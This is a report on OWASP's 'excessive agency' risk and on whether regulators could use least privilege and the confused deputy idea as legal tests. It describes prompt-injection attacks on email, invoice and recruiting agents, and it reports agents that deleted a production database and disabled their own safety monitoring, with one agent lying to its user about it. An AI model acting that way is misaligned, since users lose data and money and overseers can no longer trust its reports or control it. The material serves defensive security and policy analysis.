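# Excessive agency: how security frameworks define too much AI functionality, permission and autonomy, and whether regulators can use the definitions

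## What excessive agency means and what a legal test needs

Excessive agency is a security weakness in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The software lets the model do more than the job requires, so a mistake by the model or a trick by an attacker can lead to a damaging action. The name comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks. Engineers use the idea to decide what to remove from a system before something goes wrong. It is harder to say whether lawmakers could also use it to define when an AI system has too much autonomy.

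The standard example, from OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The job requires only reading, but the assistant's ready-made mail connector can also send messages. A stranger sends the user an email that instructs the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to an outside address, and the assistant does so. The definition covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it doesn't require an attacker. The weakness would be the same if the model had misread a harmless message and forwarded the same information by accident.

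The mail connector is a tool, a function that the model can call to act outside the conversation. OWASP calls tools "extensions" in its 2025 text, and some vendors call them "plugins" or "skills". A language model by itself only produces text. When that text is a request to a tool, ordinary software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next step. An agent is a system that repeats this loop several times, with the model choosing the actions. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals.

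A permission is what another system, here the mail server, allows the assistant's login to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, with permission to read, as opposed to permission to write, as its example. What the agent can do depends on both its tools and its permissions. If the connector has a send function but the login is read-only, an attempt to send email produces an error message. The model also has no way to send email if the login allows everything but the connector can only read.

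The stranger's email is a case of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or deployer did not give. The deployer builds or runs the agent on top of a model that the developer trained. The attack works because the model takes in the deployer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners put prompt injection first on OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks, as they had in the two years before, although recorded incidents alone would have left it off the list. OWASP explains that teams fight the attack hard, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were simply rare.

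OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually fool the model, and limiting in advance what the model can do when that happens. This is why the subject mostly concerns tools and permissions rather than the model itself.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The idea of limiting damage in advance is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computers shared by many people, and two of their eight design principles matter most here.

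Saltzer and Schroeder define least privilege as the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They give the example of an airline where a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for the flights that clerk handles. The airline may want to prevent reservation clerks from printing lists so that a police request for one reaches the right level of management. Saltzer and Schroeder support the principle mainly because it limits the harm from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege.

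The principle assumes that the job is already defined. That is reasonable for a reservation clerk, whose employer has defined it. It is less reasonable for an assistant whose instructions amount to "help me with my email", because one user may want summaries and another may want replies.

Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The system must reliably identify the source of each request, and it can't safely save time by relying on an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the authority since. OWASP applies this principle to agents, saying that the mail server or database, not the model, should decide whether an action is allowed.

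Complete mediation enforces whatever permissions exist, so it would have protected the email user only if someone had already restricted those permissions. The login was valid and had permission to send, so the server would have checked the request to forward the files and sent them.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. In their view, a violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should then review the design to see whether the trouble is real or unimportant. Engineers can tolerate frequent false alarms because each takes only an afternoon to review, but a legal test needs to be more accurate because a wrong finding can lead to a fine or the loss of a product.

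### What OWASP is, and the standing of its lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, started in December 2001 and became a US non-profit foundation in 2004. Volunteers write most of its material, which anyone can use for free. It is best known for its "top ten" lists of risks, first for web applications and now also for applications built on language models.

None of this has legal force. OWASP's *General Disclaimer* describes OWASP as a voluntary association, states that using the material creates no contract or liability, and refers readers who need legal advice to a licensed professional. OWASP (2026) announced the latest language-model list as "guidance".

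In that list excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that this edition was the first to use recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents supplied a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and practitioners' judgement supplied the rest. The ranking should be read with some care, because the project's founder, Steve Wilson, works for a security company and several such companies sponsor the project. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the practitioners' vote and the incident record agree at least on excessive agency, though Citadelo sells security testing too. The rank shows that practitioners take the problem seriously, but not whether any particular agent has too much agency.

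Organisations tend to start treating voluntary lists as standards. OWASP describes its web-application list as "primarily an awareness document" but acknowledges that organisations have treated it as a de facto standard since 2003. The same may be happening to its language-model list. Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, already uses the term and prescribes least privilege and human approval for high-impact operations.

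### Why a regulator might want these categories

Some proposals for regulating AI would allow tools that work under human direction, or narrow systems made for one task, and restrict systems that act more independently. Such a law needs a test for when a system is too autonomous. The OECD explainer suggests that policy-relevant typologies could help governments distinguish systems by level of autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact, but it does not define those levels of autonomy.

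Nobody can tell from a model's billions of numerical weights how independently it will behave in a given office on a given day. Permissions look far easier to check. The mail server already holds a record of what the email assistant's login may do, because it needs that record to answer requests. The deployer has a list of the tools the model can use. If the deployer has followed complete mediation, every request also passes through a checkpoint that can log it. An inspector with access to these records could establish in an hour or so what the assistant can do, without knowing how the model works.

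The categories also seem to fit a gap in existing law. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. As Constantin points out, the Act governs products, not how somebody deploys an agent. A mail connector that can send mail is not a defective product. The problem arises after the sale, when a deployer gives the connector to an assistant that only needs to read mail.

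The records are useful, but they supply only part of what a legal test would need. They show that the assistant can send email. Whether it should be able to depends on what its job requires, which the mail server doesn't record. OWASP traces the weakness to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and in each case it is harder to check whether the assistant has too much than to check what it has.

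### Five conditions for a legal criterion

The five conditions below are this report's own standard for judging whether a security category could serve as a legal criterion of AI autonomy. No statute or court lists them together.

1. An inspector can observe the property. The mail server's records show whether the assistant's login includes permission to send.
2. Two competent assessors, working separately, would reach the same finding. Both would record that the assistant can send email, but they might well disagree on whether a summariser that also alerts colleagues to urgent messages "needs" to.
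3. There is a threshold. "No more than twenty outgoing messages a day without a person's approval" draws a line, and "limited autonomy" does not.
4. The finding survives a change of tools or settings. An assistant that passes inspection as read-only on Monday can gain a send function on Tuesday, with no change to the model.
5. The property tracks the harm the rule aims at. A count of tools would rate an agent with twenty weather services as worse than an agent with a single tool that moves money.

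Most of the justification comes from an old argument in legal theory about rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging what someone did. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards tend to take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to behave and for adjudicators.

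Suppose a rule costs *D* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time somebody applies it. The rule is then cheaper overall once it has been applied more than *D*/*s* times. Deployers set up a great many agents, which favours a rule. But the agents' jobs vary so much that a rule fixing the proper permissions for every job would be enormously expensive to write, if anyone could write it at all. The standard "no more permission than the task needs" avoids that expense, but it leaves each deployer to guess what a court will later think the task needed.

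That guess matters because, on Kaplow's analysis, people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily work out what it requires. The first three conditions are meant to make this easier. Deployers can check compliance before switching the agent on if they can observe the property, expect an inspector to see it the same way, and tell where the limit is.

OWASP's experience suggests that even specialists find the first two conditions hard to meet. OWASP warns that its web-application list documents risks, "not necessarily easily testable issues". Insecure design, one of the ten, is beyond most forms of testing, and checking whether a company's logging works in practice takes interviews and a sample of past incident responses. Organisations that want something they can verify should use OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard instead. The warning is about web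 applications, but I see no reason why "excessive autonomy" would be easier to test than "insecure design".

A definition can fail the third condition and still be usable in law. Courts routinely apply standards such as reasonable care, and a standard need not stay vague. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when the detail is added. Court decisions could eventually define "excessive permission" quite precisely for common jobs like email or bookkeeping, but the early defendants would be judged before that meaning was settled.

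The fourth condition comes more from how computer systems work than from legal theory. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described the difficulty of determining whether a user, O'Hara, could access a certain file in any way. Besides checking O'Hara's current permissions, one must check whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An inspector of agents has the same problem, and the deployer can also swap the tools at any moment.

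The fifth condition guards against rules that catch harmless conduct or miss harmful conduct. Lawyers call these problems over- and underinclusiveness, and Kaplow also discusses them. This condition often conflicts with the third. For example, a flat ban on agents sending email without a person's approval is clear, and an inspector could check it quickly. But it would catch an assistant that sends holiday auto-replies, and it would miss an agent that cannot send email but can leak a password by opening a web page the attacker controls and writing the password into the page's address.

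## How OWASP defines excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP describes excessive agency as what lets a model's bad output, whatever its cause, become a damaging action. The excess exists before anything goes wrong, so an inspector could look for it without waiting for an accident.

### How the chain starts and ends

OWASP's 2025 entry groups the triggers into errors and attacks. In an error, the model invents something and acts on it, either because the model performs poorly or because a harmless prompt is badly written. The attacks are all forms of prompt injection. The instruction can come from a malicious user, from content the model reads, from a compromised tool that returns it along with its results, or, where several agents work together, from a compromised peer. For example, an attacker who controls a travel-booking agent could have it ask the email assistant for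 a copy of the user's passport.

OWASP describes the damage using the standard computer security categories of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (somebody alters or destroys data) and availability (a service stops working). The severity depends on which systems the application can reach. The definition sets no minimum level of damage, so it applies both to an agent that could delete a shopping list and to one that could delete a hospital's records.

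OWASP separates excessive agency from improper output handling, which is failing to check the model's output before another program uses it. A chat window that loads images automatically can leak a password through an image's address, much as an agent can by opening a web page, but without the model calling a tool. According to Invicti (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the newest list puts this automatic loading under improper output handling. An agent could therefore pass every check for excessive agency and still leak data.

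### The three causes

OWASP gives three examples of excessive functionality. In one, a deployer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. In another, a team tries out a tool during development, replaces it with a better one and forgets to disconnect the original, so the model can still call it. In the third, a tool meant to run one specific shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) fails to block other commands.

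Excessive permissions are permissions that a tool has on the systems it connects to but does not need. OWASP's example is a tool that only reads data, which requires the SQL command SELECT, but logs in to a database with an identity that can also change, add and delete records using UPDATE, INSERT and DELETE. Inspecting only the tool's functions would miss the problem, because these permissions are set in the database. OWASP also describes a tool that should open only the current user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everybody's. This creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its own authority on their behalf.

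OWASP gives a single example of excessive autonomy, a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The agent's job includes deleting documents, so it needs both the function and the permission, but it lacks a check by someone or something other than the model. OWASP asks for this check only on "high-impact actions". It gives deletions and social media posts as examples but does not define the term.

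### The mailbox example, one cause at a time

The email assistant that forwards a user's private messages to a stranger has all three kinds of excess, and OWASP offers a fix for each. The attack runs as follows:

1. The stranger's email arrives, and the assistant reads it in order to summarise it.
2. The model treats the text as an instruction and searches the inbox for sensitive information.
3. The model calls the connector's send function, with the stranger's address as the recipient.
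4. The mail server checks the assistant's login, finds that it may send, and delivers the message.

If the deployer uses a connector that can only read mail, the attack fails at step 3 because the model has no send function to call. If the deployer keeps a connector that can send mail but gives the login read-only access, the attack fails at step 4. OWASP suggests limiting access through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. To limit autonomy, the deployer can require the user to review each draft and press "send", so the user has a chance to notice a strange address.

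A little set notation shows why one fix is enough. Let *F* be the actions that the agent's tools offer, *P* the actions that other systems permit, and *U* the actions that go ahead without a person's approval. A harmful action *a* happens unsupervised only if it belongs to all three sets:

*a* ∈ *F* ∩ *P* ∩ *U*

Removing the excessive functionality, the excessive permissions or the excessive autonomy is enough to prevent the private messages from being emailed out. The attack still manipulates the model into searching the inbox, and the model may well write a misleading summary.

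A read-only connector or a read-only login is more dependable than review, which works only if the user reads the draft. The read-only fixes also don't limit a summariser, since it never needs to send anything. If the deployer also wants the assistant to answer routine messages, it has to be able to send them, so review is the only one of OWASP's three fixes that remains, even though the attack is the same.

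Something close to this has happened. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker hides an instruction in an email thread. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant instead gathers earlier messages and attachments and sends them outside the organisation. It does this with the user's own permissions, and the user does not have to click on anything.

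### Preventing the weakness and limiting the damage

OWASP lists eight measures it says can prevent excessive agency. Five limit what the agent can do, by giving it fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool, specific tools instead of open-ended ones, and fewer permissions, and by running each action under the identity of the user who asked for it. The other three are human approval, complete mediation (checking every request against security policy), and cleaning inputs and outputs. Cleaning inputs fits the list slightly less well, because it makes a harmful action less likely to be triggered but doesn't reduce the agent's functionality, permissions or autonomy.

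OWASP puts logging and rate limits in a separate group, and says they can limit the damage from excessive agency but will not prevent it. Logs help people notice that an agent is misbehaving, and rate limits give them more time to notice.

How much a rate limit helps depends on the harm. In the 2023 version of the entry, *LLM08*, the hijacked email assistant sends spam from the user's mailbox, and a cap of twenty messages an hour would stop most of it. In the 2025 version, the assistant steals sensitive information, and a single message might carry all of it, but OWASP kept rate limiting as the fallback. A regulator who borrowed the measure would need to ask whether the harm grows with the number of actions, as spam does, or can result from a single action.

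### Is a shell tool too much functionality or too much permission?

A shell tool lets a model run any operating system command. OWASP treats this as a problem of functionality and recommends replacing the shell with a narrower tool. If an application needs to save its output to a file, for example, the deployer should build a tool that only writes files.

But what a command can do also depends on the account that runs it. If the account can write to only one folder and has no network connection, most of the dangerous commands will fail. An engineer could therefore treat the same shell tool as a permission problem and fix it by restricting the account. In the notation above, a shell makes *F* so large that *F* ∩ *P* is practically the same as *P*, which means the agent can do practically anything the account can do.

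OWASP's separate list of risks for agents does not resolve the question. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, Shah's summary of the list, puts shell tools that run unvalidated commands under tool misuse, and shell commands triggered by prompt injection under unexpected code execution.

The overlap between these categories is not a problem for engineers who use them as a checklist, since a hazard that appears under two headings is harder to overlook. But a court would have difficulty if a statute attached different duties to functionality and to permissions, because two competent inspectors could classify the same shell tool differently. They would be much more likely to agree on the agent's action space, meaning everything it can do through its tools and permissions together.

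The boundary of autonomy is similarly unclear. OWASP says the approval step can be in the downstream system or in the tool itself, for instance as a confirmation routine in the function that publishes a post. A missing confirmation might therefore be a missing tool feature or a missing server setting, and an inspector would have to check for both.

Because OWASP defines each cause separately, a system can also have an excess that cannot hurt anyone. For example, if the mail connector can send but its login can only read, the send function exceeds what the job needs, but every attempt to use it fails. Removing the function is still sensible, since somebody may later widen the login's permissions. However, a law that penalised each excess by itself would punish the deployer for a function that does nothing.

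### "Excessive" means more than the intended operation needs

OWASP gives no number or scale for "excessive". Functions and permissions are excessive when they are "not needed for the intended operation" of the system. For autonomy, the test is instead whether a high-impact action goes ahead without independent verification. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, describes all three in the 2026 edition the same way, as more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary.

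Whoever builds the system decides its intended operation. In OWASP's examples, a "developer" (here meaning the deployer) states a need for an agent that reads documents, and that stated need makes any function beyond reading excessive. Suppose two companies install the same mail connector with the same login. One describes its product as a summariser, and the other as an assistant that reads, drafts and sends. Only the summariser has excessive functionality. If a third company calls its product a general office assistant, it is hard to name a common office function that would be excessive.

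This works well for engineers, who know what they are building and have no reason to deceive themselves about it. In a legal setting, a company would write the standard it is inspected against, and would have good reason to write it broadly.

The definition is still clear in some cases. A tool that the team has replaced but forgotten to remove is unnecessary, however the product is described. OWASP also describes an agent that recommends products to customers and needs only to read the product table. A deployer would struggle to justify letting that agent delete customer accounts.

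In hard cases, whether a permission is excessive often depends on how narrowly the task is described. In *OWASP ASI02*, Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose agent looks up clients for relationship managers. An attacker posing as a new manager asks for the holdings and transactions of all the richest clients, and tells the agent to write them to a shared table. The agent needs access to client records, but not to all of them at once, so the suggested remedy limits each lookup to a single client from that manager's own list. Access to all the records looks necessary if the task is "look up clients" and excessive if the task is "look up this manager's client". The 2025 entry supports the narrower description, since it calls for each action to run with the user's own minimum privileges, but it has no rule for how narrow the description should be.

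Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He told ReversingLabs, a security company, that a system that repairs itself needs the freedom to do so, and that restricting it leaves the organisation with something less capable and less secure. This is barely an objection to OWASP's definition, because the access that self-repair requires is not excessive if self-repair is part of the intended operation. The drawback is that an agent with the power to rewrite its own code can pass OWASP's test as long as the deployer wanted it to have that power.

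Maccherone also argues that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. This is a fair criticism of approval steps but a much weaker one of limits on permissions. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the identity company FusionAuth, points out in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. For example, a read-only login cannot be used to send mail, whatever the model outputs.

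### From the eighth risk to the third

Excessive agency was number eight on the 2023 list, number six on the 2025 list and number three on the list that OWASP (2026) published in early August 2026. Its three root causes have kept the same names across all three lists.

Most of the changes in 2025 were small. OWASP renamed "plugins" to "extensions", added compromised peer agents to the triggers, and added the advice about cleaning inputs. The most important change for law was to the advice on human approval. In 2023 OWASP advised deployers to have a person approve all actions, even though its example of excessive autonomy mentioned only high-impact ones. In 2025 it limited the advice to high-impact actions, so the advice and the example now match.

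The older wording set a clear threshold that an inspector could have applied easily. But it was close to useless, because an agent that asks permission before every search and every file it opens saves its user very little work. The newer wording describes a practice people might follow, but someone has to decide which actions count as high-impact.

The core of the entry seems unchanged in 2026, since the definition, three causes and main measures that Infosecurity Magazine reports match those of 2025. Most of the changes are in the surrounding material. Invicti reports that OWASP now distinguishes between a model that serves as a component in an application, which this list covers, and a model that is an actor, which the separate list for agents covers. An actor has tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. A new appendix also maps all ten risks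 to nine frameworks from OWASP and other organizations, including OWASP's system for scoring AI vulnerabilities.

Excessive agency doesn't fit neatly on either side of that distinction, because only a model with tools can have the weakness, and tools are part of what makes a model an actor. The email assistant, for example, is both a component of a mail application and something that acts on the world. OWASP deals with this by referring readers of the entry to the list for agents.

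### What the 2026 ranking measured

ReversingLabs gives the fullest account of how OWASP combined its practitioners' vote with recorded incidents. The OWASP project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. Of the 7,714 records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be classified.

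The project leaders gave the incident data only a quarter of the weight because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. A quarter is still enough to move a risk by a tier when the vote and the incident record differ widely. Misinformation, for example, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

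A ranking that draws on thousands of incidents is better than a vote alone, because it can at least show whether the risks practitioners worry about actually happen. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says the risks were purely theoretical when the project first wrote it.

It can't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody has counted the agents that work properly. Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes the rise of excessive agency to a change in how organisations use AI, from mostly simple chat interfaces in the early days to agents as the norm by 2026. If he is right, the risk may have risen only because there are more agents, and the average agent may have no more excessive agency than before.

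The counts also depend on how the classifiers handle incidents that fit more than one entry. The mailbox theft begins with prompt injection, succeeds because of excessive agency and ends in the disclosure of sensitive information, so it could belong to any of the top three entries. Prompt injection's count might be surprisingly low partly because some incidents were filed under their consequences. OWASP's own, separate explanation is that good defences keep the number down.

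How closely the vote and the data match on excessive agency is a little uncertain. Invicti says in one passage that the two fully agree only on sensitive information disclosure, and in another that they agree most clearly on excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also names excessive agency as the entry where they agree most. The safest reading is that both the vote and the data put excessive agency high on the list.

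### Least agency and the list for agents

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after work by more than a hundred contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency, but its members felt they had to go deeper into the security of agents.

The new list introduces a principle called least agency. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, deployers should grant agents only the minimum autonomy required for "safe, bounded tasks". This goes further than least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, by also limiting how much the agent may do there without checking with someone.

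"Minimum" is much easier to interpret for permissions than for autonomy, although the two principles look alike. A deployer can find the minimum permissions by removing them one at a time until removing any more would stop the job from working. Removing autonomy rarely stops the job, because a person could approve every step of nearly any task and it would still get done, only slowly. Read literally, the minimum autonomy for most tasks is therefore none, which amounts to the 2023 advice to approve everything. To be useful, least agency has to weigh the risk of an action against the time a person would spend approving it, and OWASP's formula gives no way to do that.

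The list also spreads the old entry across several new ones. Bhavsar and colleagues, who work for Galileo, which sells monitoring for agents, report that the entry on tool misuse builds directly on the 2025 measures against excessive agency. Lakera, a security company, treats tool misuse and identity abuse as the two risks through which a hijacked agent gains real power. Comparing the examples in Sotiropoulos's slides suggests that other new entries also derive from the old one.

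| Part of excessive agency | Closest risk on the list for agents | Example from Sotiropoulos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools that do too much | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent told to "clean old items" deletes valid records and sends the data outside |
| Open-ended tools such as a shell | Unexpected Code Execution | Auto-GPT, an early agent, reads a web page and runs the attacker's script |
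| Too much permission | Identity and Privilege Abuse | A coding assistant's powerful login passes to a lesser agent, which an attacker uses to delete a code repository |
| Approval as a safeguard | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant says it passed the checks |
| Damage without an attacker | Rogue Agents | A coding agent from the company Replit invents a maintenance task and deletes a production database |

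The other five risks mostly concern how problems start or spread. Agent goal hijack, supply chain vulnerabilities, memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents are all ways of giving a model bad instructions or false information. Cascading failures happen when one agent's mistake causes other agents to make mistakes.

The older categories still explain some of these cases well. The Replit agent had permission to delete a production database and could do so without anyone's approval, so under OWASP's 2025 entry it had both excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Human-agent trust exploitation is harder to explain with the entry, because the deployer had followed its advice on autonomy by having a finance worker review the payment, and the fraud still succeeded.

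Tool misuse covers risks beyond excessive agency. Bhavsar and colleagues say it covers cases where an agent stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool unsafely. Their list of attack patterns includes tools with broader permissions than the task requires, which is ordinary excessive agency. It also includes chains of calls that are each harmless alone, and approved tools used so heavily that they cause severe damage. Those two risks can remain even when a deployer limits an agent to the tools and permissions its job needs. For example, an agent that pays suppliers must be able to make payments, so it could still pay the wrong person.

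## The confused deputy problem and the failures it leaves out

The idea of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else, comes from a 1988 note about a compiler that destroyed its owner's billing records. The idea explains prompt injection well, but it fits less well when an agent goes too far without anyone tricking it.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes events from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions the machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file where it would write debugging information.

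Tymshare wanted to know which language features its customers used, so its programmers made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also contained BILL, the billing records.

A user learned the name BILL and entered it as the file for debugging output. The user wasn't allowed to write to BILL, but the compiler was. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm.

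Each permission had a sensible purpose, and Hardy finds nothing obvious to blame. The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused any file in SYSX, but somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Banning the name BILL would have meant changing the compiler every time SYSX gained another sensitive file. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when they granted the licence for an unrelated purpose.

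The operating system let the compiler write any output to any file that the user could write to or the licence covered. Debugging output should have gone only to files the user could write to, and statistics only to files the licence covered. The user could not write to BILL directly, but the licence covered it, so the compiler could write the user's debugging output there.

Least privilege would have only partly solved the problem. The compiler needed to write to one file in SYSX but had permission to write to all of them, which OWASP would now call an excessive permission. Limiting its licence to STAT would have protected the billing records. But a user could still have typed in STAT and overwritten the statistics, and least privilege could not have prevented this because the compiler needed access to that file. Hardy makes the same point in an aside to readers hoping for an easier solution.

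Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) use the story to distinguish permission from authority, which is the ability to cause an effect, directly or through other programs. The user had authority over BILL but no permission to write to it. An inspector checking a record of the user's permissions would therefore have found nothing wrong.

### Ambient authority and the capability remedy

The compiler did not specify to the operating system which of its two sources of authority it was using. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. In ordinary Unix file access, a program names a file, and whether the request succeeds depends on who is running the program.

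Tymshare first patched the problem with a command that let a program "switch hats", so that the compiler could request a file on the caller's authority. A request for BILL would then have failed. But some programs needed to switch between more than two authorities, and the patch did not extend easily to things other than files.

Hardy preferred a different remedy, the capability, which is a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it (the term is unrelated to an AI model's abilities). The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to write to BILL could not pass a capability for it, so the compiler would not need to check names.

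Hardy's company built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle, and Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than conventional ones. Hardy designed KeyKOS, so this is not an independent assessment, but Miller and colleagues are similarly favourable about the security benefits. Most computers, including those that agents run on, still rely on ambient authority.

### An agent that reads a hostile document

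Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace the same failure through an agent that handles invoices:

1. A user asks the agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the messages contains text that requests a payment.
3. The agent hands the request to a second agent that deals with finance, but does not pass on the restriction that this job was only to read.
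4. The finance agent presents a valid login, and the payment system pays.

The agent is the deputy, acting with authority from the user and the deployer. The sender of the message corresponds to the Tymshare user who typed in BILL. Like the operating system in Hardy's story, the payment system can check who is making a call but not whose instructions the caller is following.

A model merges instructions and data earlier than the Tymshare compiler did. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so it could always distinguish the file name that came from the user, but it had no way to pass that distinction to the operating system. A model reads everything as one run of text, so it may not make the distinction at all. Surapani and colleagues add that the model's choices are probabilistic, and that authority in an agent system is spread over users, deployers, sub-agents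 and outside services.

Not everyone draws the category in the same place. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy by comparing two parties' permissions. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, an agent that accesses resource *s* is a confused deputy when

(user, *s*) ∉ *R* but (agent, *s*) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it answers. OWASP advises running each action under the identity of the user who asked for it. That would solve this problem, because the database would deny access.

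The same advice does not stop an email assistant from forwarding private messages to a stranger, because the user is entitled to read and forward their own mail. Under the narrow definition, this theft does not involve a confused deputy, but Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection in general as a variant of the problem. Legislators who used the term in a statute would have to specify which meaning they intended.

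### Why language models may be inherently confusable

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that the problem is worse for language models than for ordinary programs. The article starts with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command.

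David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV, the CV can contain hidden instructions to approve the candidate. Developers can train models to favour the deployer's instructions, and deployers can label outside text as data. Both make the attack harder, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

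An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but a model is "inherently confusable". David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

This argument is stronger for models than for whole systems. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that some designs, such as CaMeL, do enforce the separation. They derive the sequence of actions only from the user's request, so nothing the agent reads later can change which tools it uses. This restriction makes the agent less useful. It can summarise a landlord's email, but it will struggle with "do whatever the landlord's email asks", because it has to choose its actions without reading the email.

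Hardy's remedy can be applied to agents, within limits. If the user passes the email assistant a capability only to read the inbox, no email can give it the right to send. A main agent could also pass a sub-agent a narrow right for one task instead of sharing its login. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no framework that enforces these limits all the way from the user to the tool. They also warn that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much.

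The remedy is weaker when the agent needs several rights at once. Hardy's compiler would have held one capability for each purpose, and fixed code would have matched each capability to its purpose. An assistant that answers mail must have the rights to search the inbox and send messages while it reads what strangers have written, and the model's output determines how it uses each right. Narrowing those rights does not necessarily help. If the assistant can reply only to the person whose message it is reading, an attacker can still send a message asking it to include the user's private information in the reply.

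For this case, David C repeats a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger cannot search the user's inbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's email can't either. The rule would be useful in law because an inspector would compare the agent's permissions with a particular person's instead of deciding what the agent's job "needs". But it would also stop the assistant from checking the user's calendar to answer a stranger who wants a meeting, which is the kind of work people buy assistants for.

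### Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

Miller and colleagues define a confused deputy as a program that somebody has manipulated into misusing its authority. Usually, the manipulator is a malicious outsider and the program itself is benign. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases that involved no outsider. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. Both considered whether to keep the safeguards, and treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

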